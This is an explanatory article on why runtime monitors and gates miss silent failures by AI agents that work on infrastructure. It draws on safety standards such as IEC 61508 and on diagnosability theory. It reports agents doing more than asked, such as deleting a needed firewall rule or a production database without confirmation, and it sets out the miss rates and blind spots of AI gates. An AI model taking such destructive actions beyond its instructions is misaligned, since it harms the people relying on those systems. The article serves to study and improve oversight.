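# Runtime monitoring of autonomous AI agents for failures that give no detectable signal

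## What does it mean for an AI agent to fail without a signal?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a file, a database or a firewall. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to propose the next command. Companies now use such agents on live infrastructure, where a single call can delete a database or cut a network connection.

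A runtime monitor is a program or person that watches an agent while it works and can raise an alarm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the automated kind as a system that tracks the agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or brings in a human. A gate is a monitor that allows or blocks each proposed call before the harness runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate named auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second language model checks the agent's riskier calls against what the user asked for and blocks those that go beyond it.

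Monitors rely on signals such as an error message, a failed health check or an odd-looking command. A failure is silent if no observation available to the people or programs in charge distinguishes it from success. An observation counts as available only if it reaches them in time and in a form they can act on.

### The deleted firewall rule

In an invented but ordinary case, a company keeps its customer database at a main site. On the first of every month, a scheduled job takes a snapshot (a complete copy of the database at that moment) and queues it to be sent to a backup site in another city. The firewall between the sites blocks all traffic except what its rules allow, and one rule allows this transfer.

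In mid-March an engineer tells an agent to remove unused firewall rules. The agent lists the rules with their hit counters, which show how often traffic has matched each rule over the past ten days. The transfer rule shows zero because no transfer ran in that time. The agent deletes it, the firewall returns a success code, and the agent reports the task done. The database still answers queries, and every health check passes.

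On 1 April the job takes its snapshot, puts it in the queue and reports success, because it checks only that the snapshot is in the queue. A separate program tries to send the snapshot, gets no answer through the firewall, and keeps retrying. The same thing happens on 1 May. On 10 May a routine task deletes local snapshots more than thirty days old, along with their queue entries, on the assumption that the backup site has a copy of each one. It deletes the only copy of the 1 April snapshot and reports success.

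The zero on the counter is realistic. According to a firewall benchmark that the security company Tenable distributes as an audit file, rules for business continuity may show a hit count of 0 if administrators review them too often. The same entry advises administrators to consider deleting unused rules. Google Cloud's *View and understand Firewall Insights* describes a tool that lists "allow" rules with no hits to help customers decide which to remove.

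The instruction is also realistic in leaving "unused" undefined. Ji and colleagues gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 infrastructure tasks, most of them deliberately vague about the action, the target or the setting. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Hints that the action would affect a shared production system barely made the agents more hesitant. These results show that agents tend to guess when they could ask, but they don't show how often agents err in daily use, because the prompts were built to be ambiguous and confirmation was switched off.

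### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for the steps between a wrong change and its harm. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it. An error is latent while it is present but undetected.

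In the example, the fault is the missing rule. It lies dormant until 1 April because nothing needs the rule before then. The transfer activates it, and from that day the backup site lacks a snapshot it should hold, which is a latent error in the company's system as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues also describe how the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. Here, the sending program fails to deliver the snapshot, and the cleanup task, which relies on that delivery, destroys the last copy.

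They define failure by a system's purpose, which its written specification may describe badly. By this definition the agent failed, because nobody wanted the backups to stop. A strict reader could still say that it did as it was told, since the rule was unused by the only measure it checked.

A failure is signalled when the system's own checks detect the loss of service and give a warning. Otherwise it is unsignalled. The checks can go wrong in two ways: they can miss a real loss, or they can raise a false alarm when there is none. (Safety standards have a narrower category, the dangerous undetected failure, which can disable a safety function without the automatic diagnostics revealing it.)

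Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering any service at all, such as a computer that no longer sends messages to its network. Engineers call a component fail-silent if it fails only in this way. They often design for it, because a stopped component spreads no wrong answers and the components around it can detect that it has stopped. A silent failure in the sense defined above is nearly the opposite, because the system keeps producing output that looks right but is wrong. If the backup job had been fail-silent, it would have sent no report on 1 April, and somebody might have asked why.

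### Silent to whom, and why

Whether a failure is silent depends on who is observing it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which a service was failing its users while the failure-detection program still rated it healthy. In some of these incidents, virtual machines had severe trouble reaching the network, but nothing was done until a customer complained. The program monitoring the machines kept receiving their "heartbeats", the regular messages that show a machine is running, because those messages took a local route that bypassed the faulty connection.

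In a gray failure, someone is already affected, and their complaint can reveal the problem. The firewall case is worse because nobody needs the backup in April or May, so no user has anything to complain about. Huang and colleagues count a moment when neither the user nor the detector observes a problem as no failure, or at most a minor latent one. The first person to notice may be whoever tries to restore the April snapshot.

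A monitor's design also determines what it can detect. Anthropic gives its auto mode classifier the user's messages and the agent's calls but removes the results that tools return, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the decision. In the firewall task, such a classifier would receive the request to remove unused rules and the call that removes one, but it would not even receive the hit counter. By contrast, the backup site's administrator could have found the problem on 2 April by checking the date of the newest file.

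An agent's failure can be silent for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Sometimes a signal existed and something discarded it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs himself. In one, a nightly summary failed two days in a row because a provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included the reason, but three programs in succession each dropped part of it, and the alert that reached Wu contained nothing useful. In the firewall case, the sending program's retries are also a discarded signal if they go to a log that nobody reads. The remedy is to get the message to someone who can act on it.

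In other cases a signal was available but nobody collected it. A backup to an external disk in Wu's system failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to scheduled programs. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis recorded as normal. Huang and colleagues add that many of the gray failures they investigated can be detected only by combining the partial views of many components. In the firewall case, a daily check on the age of the newest snapshot at the backup site would have collected the missing signal.

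In the hardest case, no available observation differs between failure and success. Suppose that in mid-March the transfer rule has no description, no document mentions the monthly copy, and the logs go back only ten days. Everything the agent or a gate can read about the rule is then the same as it would be if the rule were dead. Better reasoning about the same facts cannot help, though a colleague who remembers the transfer could. Wu defines silent failure as an error signal that never reaches a human in usable form. That definition fits discarded signals well but excludes this case, because there was no error signal.

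### Before the action and after it

An AI agent can fail with no warning beforehand that its action is wrong, no sign afterward that the action did harm, or both.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that did exactly what the user had requested, but also caused damage, and that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. The other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. Nothing in the text of the commands hinted at these side effects, but a trial run in a sandbox did, because the database shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. There was no signal before these actions because nobody had collected the evidence.

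Deleting a production database gives no signal before the action, but the loss is noticed soon afterward. An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, with no confirmation step before the call. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he was contacting the hosting company within ten minutes. The deletion of the firewall rule gives no signal before or after the action, so the harm can grow for weeks.

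How much harm that delay does depends on whether anyone can still undo the damage. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means and time available. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program responsible must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Judging reversibility from a tool's description is difficult. Sufi reviewed the paper's 148 draft ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of these, 75 stayed the same and 67 changed to harder to undo. Some of the differences depended on who could perform the recovery.

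Whether an action can be undone depends on the means and time available, as deletions at the hosting company Railway show. Until April 2026, a customer who deleted a storage volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API, the interface for other programs, took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the API that the deletion was permanent. But a host can sometimes recover data that its customer cannot. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

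Restoring a firewall rule takes a minute. Until 10 May, doing so would also have fixed everything else, because both unsent snapshots were still in the queue. After that date, it could not bring back the 1 April snapshot. The mistaken call therefore came eight weeks before the irreversible one. A gate that stops only calls that are hard to undo would have let the rule deletion through. It might have paused the snapshot deletion, but that deletion was part of a routine monthly task that was running as usual.

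### How to measure a monitor

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real failures it lets pass, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions it flags or blocks. Anthropic published both rates for auto mode in March 2026, and the counts below follow from those percentages.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | about 43 | about 9 | 52 |
| Ordinary tool calls | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 |

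The miss rate is 9 out of 52, or 17%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second check then reviews the actions the filter flagged. It removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some of the dangerous actions the filter had caught.

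Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. The gate would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless calls.

People can miss more dangerous commands than an automated check does. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, a miss rate of 86%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. It missed only six of the commands that the testers stopped, so 110 would have got past both. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

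Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor with a good AUROC can still have a high miss rate at a false-alarm rate that people will tolerate, so both rates still matter.

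These numbers depend on which failures went into the test. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Because people had noticed all of them, the 17% figure is weak evidence about failures that nobody notices. If a monitor can observe no difference between failure and success, it has to flag both equally often. Its AUROC is then 0.5, and its miss rate is 100% minus its false-alarm rate. A gate that blocks 0.4% of ordinary calls would let 99.6% of such failures through.

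## How do safety standards classify failures that nobody notices?

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has a separate class for faults that go unnoticed until the system is needed. For example, a chemical plant may rely on a valve that shuts off the flow when the pressure gets too high. The valve can stay open for years before the plant needs it. If it seizes during that time, production continues as normal, and the fault is discovered only when the pressure rises and the valve doesn't close.

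### The classes in IEC 61508

A safety function is something a system must do to bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there, such as closing a valve. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, describes such a system as a chain of sensors, a logic unit (often a computer) and devices that act, such as valves and brakes.

Engineers classify a failure in this chain by its effect and by whether automatic diagnostics reveal it. A dangerous failure can stop the safety function from working when the plant needs it, while a safe failure can trigger the function when nothing is wrong. The diagnostics reveal a detected failure while the system is running, but an undetected failure stays hidden until an emergency or a proof test, which is a periodic test for faults the diagnostics miss.

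Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* classifies a shutdown valve's failure as dangerous undetected if the valve won't close or leaks once closed, because valves have few diagnostics. If the valve closes for no reason, the failure is safe undetected.

Calling a failure "safe" means only that the protection still works. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) point out that a needless shutdown interrupts production and that restarting a plant is itself hazardous. Whether a failure is safe or dangerous also depends on the design. Losing hydraulic pressure is dangerous if the valve needs pressure to reach its safe position, but safe if the loss of pressure moves the valve there.

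Whether a failure is classed as undetected depends on which kinds of detection count. IEC 61508 bases diagnostic coverage on automatic tests alone. Hauge and colleagues also count what staff happen to notice between tests, such as a frozen pressure reading, but note that this kind of detection is more limited on installations with few or no people.

The standard also separates failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, software, operation or maintenance, and can be eliminated only by correcting that mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering condition does.

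Applying the scheme to an AI agent requires deciding which part is the safety system. The agent is closer to the plant's ordinary control system. A gate is a safety system, and each wrong call the agent makes is a demand on it. Missing a wrong call is a dangerous failure, while a false alarm is a safe failure.

The firewall example contains another safety function, the backup site, which protects the company if it loses its main database. Deleting the transfer rule disables that protection, and no automatic check reveals the loss, so this is a dangerous undetected failure. Its cause is systematic, because any agent that judges monthly traffic by a ten-day counter will delete the same rule.

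IEC 61508 mainly concerns harm to people and the environment. But under the draft scope of its next edition, engineers can also use it for systems that protect equipment or products when a failure would have serious economic effects (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from BSI, the British standards body). A system that protects a company's only customer database could reasonably qualify.

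### Diagnostic coverage and the failure-on-demand formula

Reliability engineers write a failure rate as λ (lambda), usually in failures per hour. The rate of dangerous failures, λD, is the sum of the detected part, λDD, and the undetected part, λDU. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share:

DC = λDD / λD

Suppose a device has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure every 57 years. If its diagnostics detect 90% of these failures, the rate of dangerous undetected failures (λDU) is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If they detect only 60%, λDU is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, four times as high.

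What the plant's owner wants to know is how likely the device is to be broken at the moment of need. The standard's measure is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg. Start from a proof test that has just shown the device to be working. If undetected dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability that one has occurred t hours later is 1 − e^(−λDU × t), which is close to λDU × t while that number is small. The probability therefore climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to λDU × T at the next proof test, T hours after the last one. Its average is half the final value:

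PFDavg ≈ λDU × T / 2

Hauge and colleagues explain that the factor of one half arises because a failure can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

With 90% coverage and a proof test every year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. With 60% coverage it is about 3.5 × 10⁻³. IEC 61508 groups such values into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 10⁻² up to 10⁻¹, SIL 2 from 10⁻³ up to 10⁻², SIL 3 from 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³, and SIL 4 from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴.

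| | 90% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous undetected failures per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PFDavg with yearly proof tests | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Fails about once in | 1,140 demands | 285 demands |
| Level by this measure | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |

More frequent testing can make up for weaker diagnostics. With 60% coverage, the device gets back below 10⁻³ if its owner tests it at least about every 104 days.

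The failure probability varies considerably around this average. Just before its yearly test, the device with 90% coverage has a failure probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻³, which is outside the SIL 3 range. Hauge and colleagues warn that a system's failure probability can meet its target on average but exceed it late in each test interval.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the short formula to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year and no more than twice per proof-test interval, and assumes that repairs are quick compared with that interval. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the fuller formula, which adds repair time. If every repair takes eight hours, the result for 90% coverage rises only from 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. Nine in ten dangerous failures are detected, but these contribute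 less than 2% of the total because each lasts hours, while an undetected failure lasts months.

### Failures that proof tests miss

The calculation so far assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why real tests don't find them all. Testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other tests would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure, or can't take place while the plant is running.

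A test can also exercise the wrong part of the system. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians check by feeding test gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main ports, where gas from a real leak would enter. A valve may also close during a routine test but lack the force to close against the high pressure of an emergency.

Test-independent failures are those that periodic tests cannot reveal. Their probability is added as a separate term to PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, and more frequent testing does not reduce that term. If it is 10⁻³, a device with 90% diagnostic coverage and a PFDavg of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ has a total of about 1.9 × 10⁻³. This moves the device from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2, and better diagnostics would not restore it to SIL 3.

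Engineers sometimes assume instead that a later overhaul will find what the yearly test misses. If the test finds 80% of the undetected failures and an overhaul every ten years finds the other 20%, that 20% stays hidden for an average of five years rather than six months. The failure probability becomes 0.8 + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8 times the original figure, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³.

Adding a second device helps less if some failures disable both at once, which are called common-cause failures. Suppose there are two devices with 60% coverage, either of which can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the probability that both are broken is about (λDU × T)² / 3, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The 61508 Association's formula also includes common-cause failures. If these make up 10% of the undetected failures, they add 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the independent figure. Two copies of the same language model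 are likely to share many more than 10% of their errors.

### The safe failure fraction

A low PFDavg does not by itself earn a device its level. IEC 61508 also limits the level through the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λD)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures. Suppose it is also 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With 90% coverage the fraction is (2 + 1.8) / 4, or 95%, and with 60% coverage it is 80%. The limits that Rausand lists are stricter for complex subsystems than for simple ones. For a complex device with no backup, 95% allows at most SIL 2 and 80% allows at most SIL 1. Each version in the example is therefore one level below what its PFDavg would suggest.

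A device that trips more often for no reason has a higher λS, and so a higher safe failure fraction, although it misses just as many emergencies. If λS rose fivefold to 10 × 10⁻⁶, the version with 60% coverage would reach 93% and qualify for SIL 2. Blocking more harmless calls could raise the fraction for an AI agent's gate in the same way. Hauge and colleagues exclude failures that affect neither the protection nor production, because counting those as "safe" would also inflate the fraction.

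They are sceptical of manufacturers' figures in general. Predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of what plants have observed in operation. The causes they name include optimistic estimates of diagnostic coverage and the omission of systematic failures, which a manufacturer may regard as the operator's problem.

### Hidden failures in other fields

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, separates single-point faults, which can violate a safety goal by themselves, from multiple-point faults, which do so only together with another independent fault. A multiple-point fault is latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects it within a set time. For example, the circuit that corrects memory errors may be broken while the memory still works. The car drives normally until a memory error occurs and nothing corrects it. At the strictest of the standard's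 four levels, the target is that at least 90% of the relevant multiple-point faults, measured by failure rate, are not latent.

ISO 26262 also requires a system to detect a fault and react to it within the fault tolerant time interval. This interval is the shortest time from the fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

The deadline depends on the harm. If the harm is losing the last copy of the 1 April snapshot, the interval in the firewall example is the eight weeks between the two deletions. If the harm is a fire at the main site with no fresh copy elsewhere, the interval ends as early as 1 April, when the first transfer fails. A yearly proof test would be far too infrequent for either. PFDavg would not show this, because it averages over the interval between tests and contains no deadline.

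EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic railway signalling systems, requires designers to consider how long it takes to detect a hazardous fault and then negate it by forcing the system into a safe state. Signalling systems often use two channels that must agree before a train may proceed. This protection can be lost if the second channel fails before the first channel's fault is detected and negated. If each channel fails at a rate λ and detection plus negation takes a time t, such double failures occur at a rate of about 2 × λ² × t. With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour and t at one hour, the rate is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If a fault can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, the rate is a thousand times higher.

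The nuclear standard IEEE 379 deals with undetectable failures without assigning them a probability. It explains how to apply the single-failure criterion, which requires a reactor's safety systems to still work after any single failure. It defines a failure as nondetectable if no periodic test, alarm or abnormal reading would reveal it. Designers should preferably change the system or its tests to make the failure detectable. Otherwise, they must assume that every nondetectable failure they have identified has already happened, and show that the system still works after one more failure.

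Under the same rule, the designer of the snapshot cleanup would assume that the backup site has no copy and would let the task delete a snapshot only after confirming that a readable copy exists there. This protects the snapshot without anyone having to estimate how often agents delete the wrong rule. But this approach covers only failures that somebody has thought of.

In reliability-centred maintenance, a method for planning maintenance that grew out of commercial aviation, a failure is hidden if the operating crew would not notice its effects in normal circumstances when it happens on its own. Protective equipment such as fire alarms and standby pumps often fails this way. The planner first looks for a task that would prevent the failure. If no such task is worthwhile, the planner usually schedules a failure-finding task, which serves the same purpose as a proof test. If that is also impractical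 and the hidden failure could combine with another failure to hurt someone, the method requires a redesign.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part can fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means that current controls are very unlikely to catch the failure. Teams traditionally multiplied the three scores into a risk priority number. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 10 and one with scores of 3, 10 and 6 both get 180, although the first is severe and nearly undetectable and the second is minor. The handbook that German and American car makers issued jointly in 2019 replaces the product with a table of priorities that gives most weight to severity. In a design or process analysis, the detection score usually describes tests before the product reaches the customer, so a low score does not guarantee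 that anyone would notice the failure in service. The 2019 handbook has a separate analysis for monitoring during operation.

### Harm from a system that works as designed

All of these schemes start with something that has broken or was built wrongly. ISO 21448 (2022), another standard for road vehicles, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers harm from a system that is not good enough for the situation even though nothing in it has broken.

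An automatic braking system may mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist and brake hard on a motorway. The camera and computer are working, so a diagnostic test finds no fault. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it, here the picture on the van, a triggering condition. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if the designers never considered such pictures, or in performance, if the system cannot reliably tell a picture from a person.

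This is the closest match in the safety standards to a language model's confident error. When the agent deletes the transfer rule, no component has failed, and the model is running as it was trained. The triggering condition is the combination of a rule that carries traffic once a month and a counter that covers ten days. The specification is insufficient because nobody defined "unused", and the agent's performance is insufficient because it took a zero on the counter as proof that the rule was unused.

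Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They look for triggering conditions, then improve the function or restrict its use. For example, they might forbid the firewall agent to delete a rule unless the traffic records cover at least a year. They test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system after release.

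The match is imperfect in two ways. First, engineers can describe in advance the varied roads and weather that a braking system deals with, while an infrastructure agent takes free-text instructions about systems that differ from one company to the next. Second, a driver notices when a car brakes for no reason, but watching a system after release works less well when its errors leave no trace, as with the deleted rule.

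The table compares the classes by what puts a failure into each one and what engineers must then do.

| Class | Test for belonging to it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous undetected failure (IEC 61508) | It can disable a safety function, and automatic diagnostics do not reveal it | Estimate its rate, run proof tests, and keep PFDavg within the target for the SIL |
| Latent fault (ISO 26262) | It does harm only with another fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it in time | Add detection until the share of latent faults meets the target for the level |
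| Nondetectable failure (IEEE 379) | No periodic test, alarm or odd reading would reveal it | Make it detectable, or assume that it has already happened |
| Hazardous fault awaiting negation (EN 50129) | It could be dangerous, and the system has not yet reached a safe state | Detect and negate it before a second fault is likely |
| Hidden failure (reliability-centred maintenance) | On its own, it has no effect that the crew would notice in normal circumstances | Prevent it, schedule a task to find it, or redesign the equipment |
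| High detection score (FMEA) | The team judges that current controls are unlikely to catch it | Improve the controls or the design, in order of priority |
| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | The system works as designed but is not good enough for some situation | Find the triggering conditions, improve or restrict the function, and test for unknown ones |

### How far does the scheme carry over to AI agents?

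The classes transfer easily to agents, but the arithmetic does not, partly because agents may need the safety function too often. HSE's conditions limit the formula to functions that people rarely need, but an agent that makes thousands of calls might send its gate a dangerous one every week. For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵. Anthropic's auto mode let through 17% of the dangerous actions in its published test. At one dangerous call a week, that miss rate would produce about 10⁻³ missed calls per hour, a hundred times the SIL 1 limit. The comparison is rough, because the standard's levels are meant for more serious harm than most coding errors cause.

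A deeper objection is that a constant failure rate does not suit software. It suits a relay or a valve, which can work on Monday and break on Tuesday, but a software error is present from installation and does harm whenever the right input arrives. The chance that the error is present does not grow between proof tests, so repeating the same test does not help. The first test will reveal the error if it includes the triggering input, and otherwise every repeat will miss it. The draft of the standard's definitions (IEC, 1997) gives predictability as a major difference between hardware failures and systematic failures. Engineers can predict hardware failure rates reasonably well, but they cannot put accurate statistics on systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

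Language model failures are mostly systematic. The same input can produce different outputs, so an error may appear in three runs out of ten instead of in all of them. But the probability of an error still depends on the input, and it does not grow as the model ages.

Diagnostic coverage is also hard to apply to language models, because calculating it requires the total rate of failures, both detected and undetected. Rausand describes the worksheet engineers use for this, which lists each component's failure modes, the rate of each, and whether diagnostics detect it. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a coverage figure for a gate, like auto mode's miss rate, describes only failures that somebody has already noticed. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article on the newer standard for AI in road vehicles, also notes that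 coverage calculations do not apply cleanly to machine learning. That standard requires developers to define the conditions in which the AI may operate and show that it behaves safely across a representative range of them.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by prescribing how engineers should specify, build and check a system. The third edition, for which IEC (2026) closed voting on 13 November 2026, sorts AI software into three classes according to whether known methods are good enough for it. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety standards. Class II needs further methods, and suitable ones are available. For class III, nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. According to the draft scope that BSI published, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with a separate specification. For class III, the scope mentions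 only the hardware that runs the software. A language model that chooses its own commands on live infrastructure probably belongs in class III. The new edition, expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, is therefore unlikely to offer a way to certify one.

### Can a systematic failure have a rate?

Hauge and colleagues argue that engineers should quantify systematic failures anyway. These failures can be the largest contributor to the total, so a prediction that excludes them may be far too optimistic. Failure rates from field data already include some of them. Excluding systematic failures also means that a company gets no credit for working to prevent them.

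There is also a theoretical justification. Lundteigen and Rausand note that even if a systematic fault always produces the same failure under the same condition, the condition may arrive at random. The failures then arrive at random too. For an agent, this means stating a distribution of tasks. If task x makes up a share q(x) of the work and the agent fails on it with probability f(x), the overall failure probability is:

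p = Σ q(x) × f(x)

Multiplying p, the probability of failure per task, by the number of tasks per hour gives a failure rate per hour, which answers the objection that such a rate is meaningless. But this rate depends on the workload as well as the agent, so it may change greatly when the workload does. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes half of the rules that carry only monthly traffic and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the rules it reviews at one company are of this kind, it errs on 0.5% of them, but if 20% are at another company, it errs on 10%.

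Demonstrating a low rate also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that p is below 10⁻³, a tester must run about 3,000 independent tasks from the stated distribution without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. For 10⁻⁴, the tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A new version of the model may fail on different tasks, in which case the old results no longer apply.

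Silent failures make it harder to measure an agent's failure rate by testing, because the tester has to recognise each one. If the graders notice only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³ failures per task instead of 10⁻³. Testers can address this by building tasks whose correct final state is known in advance, but they then have to guess which hidden dependencies matter. Although the resulting failure rate is useful for comparing two agents on similar work, it is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe in a company whose systems differ from those in the tests.

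The standard formula works better for the infrastructure than for the model. A backup path, like a valve, can work one week and be broken the next, even if the cause is an agent's mistake rather than wear. Suppose agents make 200 firewall changes a year and one in a thousand silently breaks the path to the backup site. The path then breaks an average of 0.2 times a year. If the company tests it only with a yearly trial restore, the average probability that it is broken at any given moment is about 0.2 × 1 / 2, or 10%. If someone checks each month that the new snapshot has arrived, the probability falls to about 0.8%.

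Both results depend on the guess of one in a thousand and assume that mistakes happen one at a time. If agents at fifty sites received an instruction such as "remove unused rules" on the same afternoon, they could break all fifty paths at once.

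## Which failures can a monitor detect in time, in principle?

A monthly check shortens the time a broken backup path stays hidden, but it saves a snapshot only if it runs before the cleanup task deletes that snapshot. Control theorists have studied this kind of deadline for machines with few sensors. Their definitions separate failures a monitor could detect in time from those it would miss even with perfect reasoning. Results from computer security and statistics show further limits on which rules a gate can enforce and how low its error rate can be.

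### Inferring a fault that no sensor reports

In the early 1990s, the engineering company Johnson Controls wanted to diagnose heating systems whose faulty parts were hard to reach. Its work with the University of Michigan led Sampath and colleagues to define diagnosability in 1995, as Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis recount in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018). The theory describes a system by its possible runs, each a sequence of events. Sensors report some events, such as a change in water flow. A fault, such as a valve sticking, is an event that no sensor reports, so a monitor has to infer it from the events that sensors do report.

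A fault is diagnosable if a monitor can always become certain of it within a fixed number of events after it happens. To state this exactly, write P(w) for what remains of a run w after erasing the unobservable events. The fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every run s that ends in f and every continuation t of at least n events:

every possible run w with P(w) = P(st) contains f

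In other words, after n more events, no fault-free run could have produced the same observations. The definition assumes that the system keeps running and producing observable events.

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, restates the condition in terms of knowledge. An observer knows that a fault has happened if every run that fits the observations contains it. The notes also cover the inference that no fault has happened, which a gate needs before it allows an irreversible action.

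A fault is undiagnosable if some faulty run and some normal run look the same however long they continue. Lafortune and colleagues explain that a computer can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system's model side by side, in time that grows only polynomially with the model's size.

A similar argument applies to a single moment. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that if a good state and a bad state produce the same observation, no monitor that relies only on that observation can be right about both.

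### The firewall example in three versions

In the firewall example, the fault is that the agent breaks the backup path by deleting the transfer rule. In the normal run, the agent deletes an unneeded rule. The forbidden action is deleting a snapshot that has no copy elsewhere.

Suppose first that the monitor receives only two kinds of event: "apply succeeded" when the firewall accepts a change, and "service healthy" from a daily health check. Both runs produce one "apply succeeded" followed by a daily "service healthy". No value of n is large enough, so the fault is not diagnosable.

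Suppose an audit also runs on the last day of each quarter, comparing the backup site's files with the list of snapshots and reporting "copy missing" if one is absent. The audit on 31 March finds nothing wrong, because the 1 March snapshot arrived before the agent deleted the rule. The audit on 30 June reports "copy missing", which never happens in the normal run, so the fault is diagnosable. But the report comes too late, because the cleanup task has already deleted the only copies of two snapshots, one on 10 May and one on 10 June.

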